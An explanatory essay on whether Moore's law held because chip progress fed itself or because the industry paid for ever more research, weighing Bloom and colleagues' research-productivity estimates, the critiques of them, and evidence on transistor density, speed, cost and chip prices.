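# Was Moore's law self-reinforcing, or bought with rising research investment?

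## What did Moore's law measure, and what would make it self-reinforcing or bought?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, first described a doubling every year in 1965, then revised it to every two years in 1975. The revised version held up for decades. *The Node Is Nonsense*, an article by Samuel K. Moore on how the industry measures itself, reports that the transistor count of a single chip rose about 15-million-fold between 1971, when Intel released its first microprocessor, and 2020, which is just under 24 doublings in 49 years.

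There are two common explanations for why Moore's law held for so long. One is that progress was self-reinforcing, because better computers helped engineers design and make better chips, and cheaper chips enlarged the market that paid for research. The other is that firms kept up the pace only by spending ever more on researchers, equipment and factories. The question has new interest because AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI systems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether that loop could sustain itself and compare it with older industries, including semiconductors.

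### Chips and how factories make them

A transistor is an electrical switch. In the kind used in modern chips, current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, and the voltage on a third terminal between them, the gate, turns the current on or off. Transistors with shorter gates generally switched faster, so engineers tracked gate length closely for decades. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring that connects them. Before integrated circuits, engineers assembled circuits from separate parts.

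Manufacturers make many chips at a time on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it through a plate called a mask, wash away part of the film, and then etch or treat the exposed silicon. The printing step is called lithography. After many rounds, which build up the chips layer by layer, they cut the wafer into chips and discard the ones that fail. The share that works is called the yield, and the factory is called a fab. For a given manufacturing process, a wafer costs about the same to process whether its pattern holds few transistors or many, which is the basic reason shrinking transistors pays.

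A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. Into the 1990s, Samuel K. Moore explains, nodes were named after the gate length, which was about the same as half the spacing of the metal wires. Each generation made these features about 30 percent smaller. Because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, a transistor then took up about half the area, and twice as many fitted on the same silicon. From the mid-1990s chipmakers shortened gates faster than other features, and node names stopped matching a physical length. They now give only the order of the generations. Transistors of the "130-nanometre" node had 70-nanometre gates, while Intel's "22-nanometre" transistors of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates. On the "2-nanometre" chips that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, began to make in volume in late 2025, neighbouring gates are almost 50 nanometres apart.

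### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

Moore's first claim, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about the cost per component of a circuit. His *1995 SPIE Speech* defines a component as a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor. Putting more components on the same piece of silicon in the same package lowers the cost of each almost in proportion, until the yield drops so far that the cost per component rises again. So at any date there is a number of components per circuit at which each is cheapest. That number was about ten in 1962 and fifty in 1965.

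The number of components per circuit that gave the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for this to stop for at least ten years. He expected the number to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He extrapolated from only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the origin of the forecast. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. The circuit with the lowest cost per component in 1970 would therefore have twenty times as many components as its 1965 equivalent but cost only about twice as much.

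Moore thought yields could rise as high as was economically justified without new fundamental research. "Only the engineering effort is needed," he wrote. He did not estimate how much engineering effort it would take, or whether the amount would grow.

Ten years later, now at Intel, Moore changed both the rate and the quantity measured. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) plotted the component count of complex circuits by year of introduction and did not mention the count with the lowest cost per component. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000-fold, which he split into three sources. The doublings in this table are base-2 logarithms of his factors.

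| Source of the gain | Factor, 1959–1975 | In doublings | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 | No reason to expect a change of trend |
| Finer lines and spaces | about 32 | 5 | No slowing in the near future |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.6 | At most another factor of four |

"Cleverness" here means packing components more tightly. Engineers had learned to use less of the surface for wiring and for the gaps that isolate components, and to make the components themselves as small as the process allowed. This had contributed more than either larger chips or finer lines, but it was nearly exhausted because a layout with no wasted space cannot get tighter. Moore therefore expected the rate to fall to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. That is close to the rate in his own figures for larger chips and finer lines,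 which had together supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years.

The 1975 paper also shows that the smooth line was a sum of separate trends with separate limits, and Moore could see one of them ending. For the total to stay smooth over the following decades, somebody had to keep the remaining trends going or find new ones.

### Count, density, cost and speed

People use "Moore's law" for at least four quantities, which for a long time rose together and need not.

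The usual measure is the number of transistors per chip, which can grow simply because chips get bigger, as the factor of 20 for area shows. Density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, doesn't depend on chip size. It was about 100 million at the 7-nanometre node. Density also varies within a chip, because memory blocks are denser than logic blocks. The densest memory array that Samuel K. Moore reports, on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, held the equivalent of 286 million transistors per square millimetre.

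Cost per transistor depends on both density and the cost of a finished wafer. If a new node doubles both, the transistor count rises on schedule but each transistor costs the same. Performance, meaning speed and energy use, is a separate measure. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law*, shrinking alone stopped bringing these gains in the early 2000s, and Intel and others had to add new materials and new transistor shapes to get them. Density still doubled with each generation.

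*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the main economic work on the subject, uses the transistor count because it is the original and best-known version of the law. The paper treats the count as growing at a constant 35 percent a year, continuously compounded, which is equivalent to doubling every two years or rising 41 percent from one year to the next. Using the transistor count is defensible, but it affects the results.

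### The research equation

To separate the two accounts one needs a way to say how progress depends on research. Economists mostly use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies, and that others have since applied to single technologies:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

A is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors on a chip. The left-hand side is a percentage per year, so under Moore's law it stays at about 35 percent. α is a constant that makes the units on both sides match.

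S is research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. A firm that spends $200 million in a year when such a worker costs $100,000 has a research effort of 2,000, even if half of the money goes on machines and materials. Bloom and colleagues divide by the wage because wages rise as an economy's technology improves. Without this correction, research would seem to get less productive even in an economy where a fixed number of researchers could keep growth going forever. The correction also gives less weight to less talented recruits, on the assumption that they earn less.

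The exponent λ measures returns to scale, or how much faster progress goes when more people work on it at once. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, some added researchers duplicate others' work. The parameter β measures diminishing returns, or how quickly research gets less productive as the technology advances. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort, or the percentage growth per researcher.

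We can see what β does in an example where λ = 1, research effort is fixed, and a technology initially doubles every two years.

| Doublings achieved so far | Time per doubling, β = 0 | Time per doubling, β = 0.5 | Effort needed to keep a two-year doubling if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 1 |
| 2 | 2 years | 4 years | 2 |
| 4 | 2 years | 8 years | 4 |
| 6 | 2 years | 16 years | 8 |

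With β = 0, a laboratory can sustain exponential growth indefinitely with the same staff. With β = 0.5, research productivity halves every two doublings of the transistor count, so the laboratory must double in size over the same period to keep the growth rate constant. In the third column of the table, the number of transistors researchers add each year keeps rising while the percentage increase shrinks, so a positive β does not mean that they are finding less in absolute terms. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this about their own title, writing that a more accurate question might be whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

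If growth is to stay constant, the fall in A^(−β) must exactly cancel the rise in S^λ. That happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of S, so that

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of S = λ ÷ β = r

The ratio r is the returns to research effort. In steady growth, it is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the table, r is 2. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to estimate the equation, treats r as the number that matters most for long-run behaviour.

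For chips, Bloom and colleagues find that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8 percent a year. With λ set to 1, dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2 and so an r of about 5. They choose this λ partly because the wage correction already covers the hiring of weaker researchers, and partly because duplication should be less of a problem when a field grows gradually. When they check the result with λ = 0.75, β falls to about 0.15 and r is unchanged. In general, a record of steady growth determines the ratio of λ to β but gives very little information about either one alone.

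The value of r also depends on how A is measured. The number of transistors that fit on a given area is inversely proportional to the square of their width. If A tracked the reduction in width instead of the number of transistors, the same history would show half the growth rate for the same research effort, and r would be about 2.5 instead of 5, though both figures are valid. Erdil and colleagues list this among the method's standing difficulties, since for many technologies it is unclear whether A should be a given series, its logarithm or its exponential. An r of 5 for transistor counts therefore can't be compared directly with an r for another technology measured in a different unit.

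### The two accounts as claims one can test

To say that Moore's law was "bought" is to say that progress would have slowed if research effort had stayed constant. In the equation, this means that β is above zero. The obvious evidence is that effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same. If β had been zero and λ one, the growth rate should also have risen 18-fold.

That inference assumes that research effort affects growth. If λ were zero, growth would proceed at the same pace however many researchers the industry hired, and we could infer nothing about β from a steady growth rate and a rising S. This seems implausible for chipmaking, where every generation visibly came out of laboratories, but Erdil and colleagues report that for many technologies no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than the assumption that λ is zero. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*,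 an essay on Kevin Kelly's site The Technium, takes a similar view on other grounds. It argues that the regularity of the curve originates within the technology, although it grants that money can change the slope. So besides the trends in growth and research input, the case for "bought" needs evidence of what the additional researchers and machines were for, and of why a later doubling could not have happened without them.

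Moore's law was self-reinforcing if progress in chips raised the inputs to further progress. The test is whether engineers would have had worse tools, or firms less money for research, if chips had not improved. Chip progress could have raised the inputs in three ways.

- Tools: better chips make better computers, which engineers use to design chips and to run the factories. Gordon Moore had the beginnings of this in 1965, when he suggested that "newly devised design automation procedures" might turn a logic diagram into hardware without special engineering.
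- Funding: better and cheaper chips sell in larger numbers for more purposes, and the sales pay for the next round of research.
- Shared expectations: once firms believe that the doubling will continue, each of them invests so as not to fall behind it, and an industry roadmap can set the dates. Moore himself, whom The Technium quotes from a 1996 article, called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy."

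These routes enter the equation in different places. Funding works through S, because more sales lead to more research spending. Expectations also work through S, at least where they lead firms to spend more than they otherwise would. Better tools raise research productivity instead, because research effort is spending divided by wages, and a computer that becomes a hundred times faster for the same price leaves S unchanged. The β of 0.2 is therefore a net figure, in which the rising difficulty of the work outweighed whatever help chip engineers got from better computers. That help could still have been large, and without it the measured β might have been a good deal higher.

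So the two accounts address different questions. The "bought" account concerns what would have happened if research effort had stayed constant, while the self-reinforcing account concerns why effort grew and what made it effective. If a chip company uses the profits from one generation to hire twice as many engineers for the next, its progress is bought, in the sense that it would have slowed without the extra engineers, but it is also self-reinforcing, because earlier progress funded them. Bloom and colleagues, whose numbers are the main evidence for the "bought" account, suggest a similar reason why research grew so fast. Chips had so many uses, and demand for better ones grew so quickly, that the industry found it worthwhile to keep paying for research even as it became less productive. They present this explanation as plausible but do not test it.

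Feedback can be real but too weak to sustain progress by itself. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology feeds back into its own improvement, and they reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for feedback that meets a much stricter test. The test uses an elasticity, the percentage by which the yearly addition to A rises when A rises by 1 percent and outside inputs are held fixed. Growth speeds up if the elasticity is above 1, stays exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1. In the equation above, with S fixed, the elasticity is 1 − β. Cunningham and colleagues put it well below 1 for traditional industries, including semiconductors. For chips, "well below" seems too strong, because the numbers from Bloom and colleagues give 0.8, which is closer to 1 than in nearly every other case they measured.

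If every doubling of the transistor count had by itself brought in enough money to raise research effort by about 15 percent (2 to the power 0.2), that would have supplied the missing 0.2, and chips could have kept their two-year pace with no growing input from anywhere else. Research effort did rise by roughly that much per doubling, but the two accounts leave open how much of the rise came from the chips themselves, and how much from a growing world economy, from governments and from investors who would have put up the money anyway.

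## How much did research effort grow to keep the doublings coming?

The main evidence that Moore's law was bought with rising research investment is that research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew at a constant rate, so in their calculation research productivity must fall by the same factor. That is 6.8 percent a year, or a halving about every ten years. The whole result therefore depends on how they added up the industry's research spending, and their totals changed a great deal between drafts.

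### Adding up the research budgets

The data cover companies from around the world: 30 chip firms, including Intel, Fairchild, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung, and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. Most of the spending figures come from Compustat, a database of company accounts. Chipmakers buy much of their manufacturing technology from equipment firms, so a count without those firms would miss part of the research behind smaller transistors.

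Many of these companies also did research on other products, such as computers and televisions, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the semiconductor share. If a fifth of a firm's US patents over several years were in the semiconductor class, they counted a fifth of its research budget. They did this for every firm in their "narrow" measure, but only for conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba in their "broad" measure, where they counted the full research budgets of specialised chip firms such as Intel.

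The choice of measure makes a big difference for Intel, because semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of its patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010. The narrow measure therefore leaves out more than nine-tenths of its recent research, much of which probably had little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. But patents are a rough guide to spending, because a patent can cost far more to produce in one field than in another, and some relevant work, such as lithography optics, can fall into other patent classes.

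To turn spending into research effort, Bloom and colleagues divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. But the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. If so, the pay of equally able graduates rose faster than this average, and research effort grew more slowly than estimated. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) tests this by adding 1 percentage point a year to wage growth, which changes the decline in research productivity from 6.8 to 5.8 percent a year. Dividing by GDP per person instead gives a decline of 5.6 percent a year. Over 43 years, these two lower rates imply that effort rose about 12-fold and 11-fold, respectively. The choice of wage therefore affects the estimate, but less than the choice of which research to count.

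The appendix also has a check that does not assume constant growth in transistor counts. It instead uses total factor productivity in US semiconductor manufacturing, which measures how much the industry produces from a given quantity of inputs, and compares this with research spending five years earlier. With GDP per person as the wage, research productivity fell by 4.4 percent a year between 1975 and 2011. This is slower than the decline for transistor counts, but it still halves research productivity about every 16 years.

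### Why the estimates run from 8-fold to 350-fold

Bloom and colleagues repeated the main calculation with several definitions of relevant research:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10.3 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 14.5 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12.3 |
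| Broad, conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9.1 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |
| Intel and AMD only, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |

Judging by the other rows, the baseline is the broad measure with every firm at full weight. Research effort rises 18-fold on the broad measure but only 8-fold on the narrow one, because firms like Intel moved into other kinds of research and the narrow measure excludes most of that later spending.

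The "newer firms" at half weight include Micron and SK Hynix, which mainly make memory chips, and firms that make chips for televisions and cars. Research on these chips may not belong in the total, because the transistor counts come from processors. But memory research may deserve full weight, since both kinds of chip need smaller transistors and methods developed for one can help with the other. Surprisingly, giving these firms and the conglomerates less weight makes the estimated rise larger. This is probably because conglomerates did a bigger share of the industry's research in 1971 than in 2014, so halving their budgets shrinks the starting total proportionally more than the final one.

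The figure of about 350 for Intel mostly reflects how small the company was in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research in the baseline. In an earlier draft of the paper, Intel's total research effort, without any patent adjustment, rose 1,265-fold. Combined with the industry's 18-fold rise, those figures put Intel's share in 2014 between a quarter and a third. Much of Intel's growth therefore came from its rising share of the industry's research, so the 350 doesn't measure the increase in effort that Moore's law required.

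Published estimates of the growth in research effort across the whole industry range from 8-fold to 26-fold. At one doubling every two years, effort had to rise by between 10 and 16 percent for each doubling of the transistor count. This range is narrower because the differences compound over more than 21 doublings. These estimates would put r, the returns to research effort, between about 4.6 and 7.3, compared with about 5 in the baseline.

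### Why earlier drafts said 25 and 75

In a draft dated 4 January 2017, Bloom and colleagues reported that research effort had risen 78-fold, and the abstract said "more than 75 times". On the same day, the economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, quoted an abstract that said "more than 25 times", presumably from an earlier version. By September 2017 Bloom and colleagues had revised the figure to 18-fold, and they kept it in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

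The January draft used spending data that Bloom and colleagues had compiled with Unni Pillai, an economist who studies the semiconductor industry. It counted the whole research budget for most firms, but only 21 percent of Motorola's and 50 percent of Texas Instruments', because both also made many other products. Leaving out equipment makers reduced the 78-fold rise to 25-fold, which probably explains the number in the abstract DeLong quoted. A wider list of firms gave a 44-fold rise without equipment makers and an 89-fold rise with them. Equipment research in these data evidently grew from a very small base.

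The January draft left out semiconductor research at large diversified companies, including AT&T, IBM, RCA, Philips, Siemens, Toshiba and Hitachi. Several were major centres of chip research in the early 1970s. AT&T owned Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. Pillai had recommended the measure that gave 89-fold growth, but said it might slightly overstate the growth of research because AT&T and IBM were missing. Bloom and colleagues chose the 78-fold figure to be cautious, and said they were working on a way to estimate the large firms' semiconductor spending from patents.

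Adding the conglomerates changed the estimates much more than "slightly". Intel's share of all semiconductor research in 1971 dropped from 2.7 percent in the January draft to 0.4 percent in September. If Intel's own spending figure for 1971 stayed the same, the revision must have made the industry total for that year almost seven times as large. Because estimated research growth fell from 78-fold to 18-fold, the revision would then have raised the total for 2014 by only about 60 percent. The January draft had therefore missed a much larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014.

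This episode is a good reason not to take the number 18 too literally. The estimate divides by a small, poorly recorded quantity from 1971, so any research missing from that year inflates the result in proportion. Yearly growth rates are less sensitive. The correction reduced the total rise by a factor of more than four, but lowered the growth rate of effort only from 10.1 to 6.8 percent a year.

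### Could the rest of the rise be a measurement error?

Some early research may still be missing. The series covers companies, so it leaves out work at universities and in government laboratories. If they did a larger share of chip research in 1971 than in 2014, the true rise was smaller than 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that undercounting the early years could mislead them. But if the 2014 total is correct, effort stayed constant only if the series misses about 94 percent of the research done in 1971. Even a second correction as large as the one in 2017 would leave a fourfold rise.

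Chip engineers can also borrow discoveries from other fields, such as materials science, that don't appear in the industry's research budgets. Bloom and colleagues note that this borrowing raises measured research productivity, so it cannot by itself produce a decline. But if the industry borrowed more in the 1970s than later, part of the measured decline would come from the drop in outside help. In the January draft, they raised this possibility and said they knew of no evidence for it.

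The most detailed criticism of the input data comes from Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They show that four assumptions, which they call "a priori not implausible", would turn the 18-fold rise into a fall by half:

1. Use the narrow measure, which excludes research outside semiconductors. The rise becomes 8-fold.
2. Suppose that half of the remaining research in 2014 was on other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors. The rise becomes fourfold.
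3. Suppose that the typical semiconductor researcher became less talented and produced a quarter as many ideas. The rise disappears.
4. Suppose that the firms became older and more bureaucratic, which doubled the number of researchers needed for the same result. Effort then falls by half.

The narrow measure is reasonable, and is one of Bloom and colleagues' own estimates. The next adjustment is also in the right direction, because the semiconductor patent class covers much more than processors, but the factor of two is a guess. With both adjustments, research effort still rises fourfold, or about 3 percent a year, so progress would still have needed increasing amounts of research.

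The talent adjustment affects the result most and has weaker support. Bloom and colleagues rely on the wage correction to account for talent, but Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies much less than ability. Their example is Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, who was a far better engineer than most. In 1976 he earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 1.22 times the average income of a male graduate in the data.

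This is a fair objection to using wages as a measure of ability, but it changes the trend only if the average ability of chip researchers fell. Guzey and colleagues suggest that it did, because the most talented people moved into software, and point out that Google now employs more Harvard and MIT alumni than any other company. They assume that the typical researcher went from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability. They use studies of mathematically gifted young people in the United States, in which those above the 99.75th percentile were about six times as likely to obtain a patent as those between the 99th and 99.25th. Scaling this ratio down for the smaller assumed drop in ability gives their factor of four.

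Those studies compare how likely people are to become inventors, not the output of working chip researchers, among whom the difference could be much smaller. The half-percentile drop is also an illustration, not an estimate. So talent could account for some of the rise in measured effort, but there is little reason to think it accounts for a factor of four.

The last assumption, about bureaucracy, doesn't really undermine the count, because if a large old firm needs twice as many people to make the same progress, the industry still has to pay for them. Research would then have become less productive because of how firms were organised, not because the technical problems got harder. That matters for explaining the decline and for whether a better-run industry could have avoided it, but under either explanation companies kept up the doublings by hiring more people.

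Guzey and colleagues think it implausible that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. They aimed to show that the size of the estimate is not robust. In a reply of September 2021, which the essay reproduces, Bloom and colleagues wrote that their finding would be wrong only if the worldwide number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, had been the same in 1975 and 2005. The reply does not answer each adjustment individually. Both sides therefore agree that effort rose, but they disagree about how precisely the increase can be estimated.

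### Objections that leave the count alone

Some critics dispute the conclusion that ideas became "harder to find", not the spending data. DeLong was not surprised that chips tens of millions of times denser than those of the early 1970s needed 25 times as many researchers for the next doubling. Guzey and colleagues similarly point out that the number of transistors added per chip each year was about 1.16 million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. If each added transistor counts equally, research became about 64,000 times more productive.

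Bloom and colleagues reply that they ask about exponential growth because ideas have no natural unit. This is the right question for Moore's law because the law describes a constant percentage growth rate.

One challenge to the broader claim that research is getting less productive measures output by patents. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017 across all US firms that did research, although they fell among the listed companies in Compustat. This has little bearing on the chip result, which measures output by transistor count. However, Compustat also supplied most of the chip data, so small private firms may be missing. Their absence would affect the trend only if their share of chip research changed substantially.

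### Spending after 2014

The 18-fold figure compares only the start and end of the period, and research effort grew unevenly in between. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again*, a blog essay that plots the same data adjusted for inflation, shows research spending growing exponentially until about 2000, levelling off, and then rising again from 2010. The plateau is a useful test of the research equation. With a β of 0.2, five doublings at constant effort should have halved the growth rate, so the test is whether chips kept improving at the old pace in those years.

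The industry series that Bloom and colleagues built ends in 2014. Soft Machines puts Intel's research spending alone at $12 billion in 2015, slightly less than the UK government's entire research budget. It also projects that the next doubling of processor performance would cost more than $100 billion in research. This probably overstates the cost of another doubling under Moore's law, which concerns the number of transistors, because growth in processor performance had slowed much more than growth in transistor numbers.

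The number of firms doing the most advanced work was falling at the same time. Four companies remained at the 10-nanometre node: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries then withdrew, leaving three at 7 nanometres. As firms drop out, each survivor's budget can rise quickly while the industry's total grows slowly or not at all, so spending by Intel or TSMC is a poor guide to the total.

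If effort had continued to grow at 6.8 percent a year, it would have reached about 41 times its 1971 level by 2026. That is an extrapolation, and an actual count would depend even more on which research it included. Nvidia, for example, designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. Increases in its spending on AI processor design raise the broad measure of research effort, even though much of that work does nothing to make transistors smaller. A series that ran to 2026 would need to separate chip design from manufacturing research to show how much research the latest doublings took.

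## Did chips really improve at a constant rate?

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell 18-fold, assuming that transistor counts grew by a steady 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. They argue that any slowing of Moore's law would strengthen their finding, because research productivity would then have fallen further. That is true of a slowdown near the end of the period. But if growth was faster in 2014 than in 1971, research productivity fell by less than they estimate. Some measures of chip progress did speed up in the 1990s.

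### Transistor size and density

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, measured how long Intel took to make the smallest feature on its processors 30 percent narrower. This took 2.9 years on average between 1971 and 1994, and 1.9 years between 1994 and 2014. If transistor density rose with the inverse square of feature width, it grew about 25 percent a year in the first period and about 38 percent in the second, continuously compounded.

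Part of this acceleration was Intel catching up. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) compares the dates at which Intel and the makers of memory chips first used each node. Intel was three years behind in 1991 and caught up in 1997. But the leading edge of the industry also went from introducing a new node every three years to every two during the 1990s, so most of the speed-up seems to be real.

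If growth in 2014 was about one and a half times as fast as in 1971, an 18-fold rise in research effort implies a 12-fold fall in research productivity, rather than the 18-fold fall implied by constant growth.

However, chips did not always become denser in proportion as their features shrank. Figures Intel showed investors in 2015 imply that the average area per transistor shrank by 38 percent per node between 2002 and 2012, rather than by half, because the wiring between transistors took up more of the space. At that rate, density doubled only every 2.9 years, and the estimated fall in research productivity returns to about 18-fold. Flamm is suspicious of these figures because a reduction of exactly 38 percent at five nodes in a row looks more like a fitted trend than a set of measurements.

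Over the whole period, density grew more slowly than the transistor count. Byrne and colleagues estimate that component area shrank about 400,000-fold between 1969 and 2014, halving every 2.4 years, or 29 percent a year. If density is the measure of technology, r (the number of doublings per doubling of research effort) would be about 4 instead of 5. The count rose faster because chips got larger and engineers found better layouts. The gap was especially wide for early memory chips. From the mid-1970s, these chips stored four times as much with each three-year node, although smaller features alone would only have doubled their capacity.

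According to the research equation, growth should have halved during the plateau in research spending between 2000 and 2010. But Intel took an average of 1.9 years per node in both 1994–2004 and 2004–2014. New processes take years to develop, so the industry may still have been drawing on research from the 1990s. Even so, the equation predicts the pace within a single decade poorly, and it is safer to use it only for the long-run average.

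### Speed and energy

Growth in processor speed slowed much earlier than growth in density. Flamm, like Byrne and colleagues, measures speed with test scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that times computers on a fixed set of programs. Flamm finds that the scores of Intel desktop processors on non-mathematical programs rose 58 percent a year in 1995–2000, 33 percent in 2000–2004 and only 17 percent in 2005–2016. On heavily mathematical programs, scores rose about 25 percent a year in 2005–2016.

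Dennard scaling, the standard theory of how shrinking transistors affects their speed and energy use, implies that a transistor 30 percent shorter switches in 30 percent less time and uses half the power. The energy for one switch is power multiplied by time, so it should fall to about 0.35 of its previous value at each node. With a new node every two years, it would fall by about 41 percent a year, faster than the gain in density.

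In practice, energy use stopped falling this quickly, and by about 2004 chips produced too much heat for manufacturers to keep raising the clock rate, the number of processing steps per second. Instead, they used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them. If a tenth of a task has to run in sequence, even an unlimited number of cores can't make the task more than ten times faster. Heat also limits how many cores can run at full speed together. One model that Flamm cites projected that up to half of a chip might have to stay switched off by 2018.

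A transistor added in 2010 did less for the speed of an ordinary program than one added in 1995, so anyone who measured A by speed would find a steeper fall in research productivity than Bloom and colleagues did.

### Cost per transistor

Flamm calculates how fast Moore's law should have reduced the cost per transistor. If the cost of processing a given area stayed constant, halving the area per transistor every three years would reduce the cost per transistor by 21 percent a year, and halving it every two years would reduce the cost by almost 30 percent a year.

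Each new node made wafers more expensive to process, but manufacturers offset most of this by occasionally moving to larger wafers and by raising yields. The last move, to 300-millimetre wafers, came around 2002. Intel had expected 450-millimetre wafers at its 22-nanometre node in 2012, but they never arrived. According to Intel's 2015 figures, processing a given area of wafer cost about 2.5 times as much at the 14-nanometre node as at the 130-nanometre node twelve years earlier.

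Nobody outside Intel knows exactly how fast its costs fell, and the company has published conflicting figures on whether the decline slowed. A chart from 2012 shows the cost per transistor falling by about 30 percent a year in the early 2000s and 18 percent a year after 2007. The 2015 version shows no slowdown, with declines of only 12 to 18 percent a year over the same nodes, followed by a slightly faster 19 percent at 14 nanometres. Flamm thinks the charts differ mainly because Intel changed its definition of density, from the transistors on real chips to a theoretical figure that ignores the extra space real layouts need.

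But Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay other companies to make them, all complained that the decline in their manufacturing costs had slowed or stopped around the 20-nanometre node. In 2015 Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation for their graphics chips and stayed at 28 nanometres for five years.

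These accounts can both be right, because the cost of a transistor depends on how many chips a company makes from one design. A set of masks cost at most $700,000 at the 130-nanometre node but $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. Intel could spread the cost of its masks over hundreds of millions of processors a year. For a company that needs only a few thousand wafers, the masks can cost more per wafer than the factory equipment. So after about 2012, transistors probably kept getting cheaper for the largest producers but got little or no cheaper for many smaller customers.

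### What happened to chip prices

Price indexes estimate how quickly a chip of given quality gets cheaper, so they combine changes in cost, performance and profit margins. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2008) tested whether the changes in trend were larger than chance would produce. For microprocessors, it found clear breaks in 1994 and 2001. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 30 percent a year before 1994, 63 percent a year from 1994 to 2001, and about 40 percent a year from 2001 to 2004.

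To explain why Intel's prices fell faster in the 1990s and more slowly after 2001, Aizcorbe and colleagues split the price changes into the markup over cost, the cost per transistor, and a remainder for quality that the number of transistors doesn't capture. The first two explained only about a quarter of the acceleration in the 1990s. They attribute the rest mainly to better processor designs and to buyers who were willing to pay more for speed. The slowdown after 2001 came largely from Intel's markup recovering from a low, while new nodes still arrived every two years. They conclude that technical progress sped up in the 1990s, though by less than the price declines did, and that it didn't slow around 2001.

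The disagreement over later years is much larger. The US government's producer price index shows microprocessor prices falling by 6 percent a year between 2009 and 2013. Byrne and colleagues argue that prices actually fell by 42 percent a year, and that the official index missed most of the decline because Intel had changed how it set its list prices.

The official index follows the price of each model over time. In 2000, Intel cut the list price of every existing desktop processor within a year of its introduction. By the early 2010s, it did so for only about a fifth of them. Suppose a processor costs $300, and a year later Intel introduces one that is 30 percent faster for the same $300 without changing the price of the old one. Buyers get more for their money, but no model has become cheaper, so the index does not fall.

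Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how much buyers pay for quality and then asks how the price of a given quality changes from one year to the next. They measured quality by SPEC scores and used only prices from a model's first year, before an outdated list price could distort the result. They also tried other versions:

| Average yearly fall in microprocessor prices | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
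|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

The technical features in the last row include the clock rate, the number of cores and the amount of on-chip memory. Flamm prefers an index that includes such features, and his own shows prices falling by only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He objects to using SPEC scores alone because features also affect what a chip costs to make, so leaving them out can bias the result. In a market he simulated, the quality-adjusted price falls by $10, but a regression that controls only for speed estimates a fall of $75. Flamm also cites a 2017 study by Sawyer and So, who added technical features to the SPEC scores and found much slower price declines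 after 2009.

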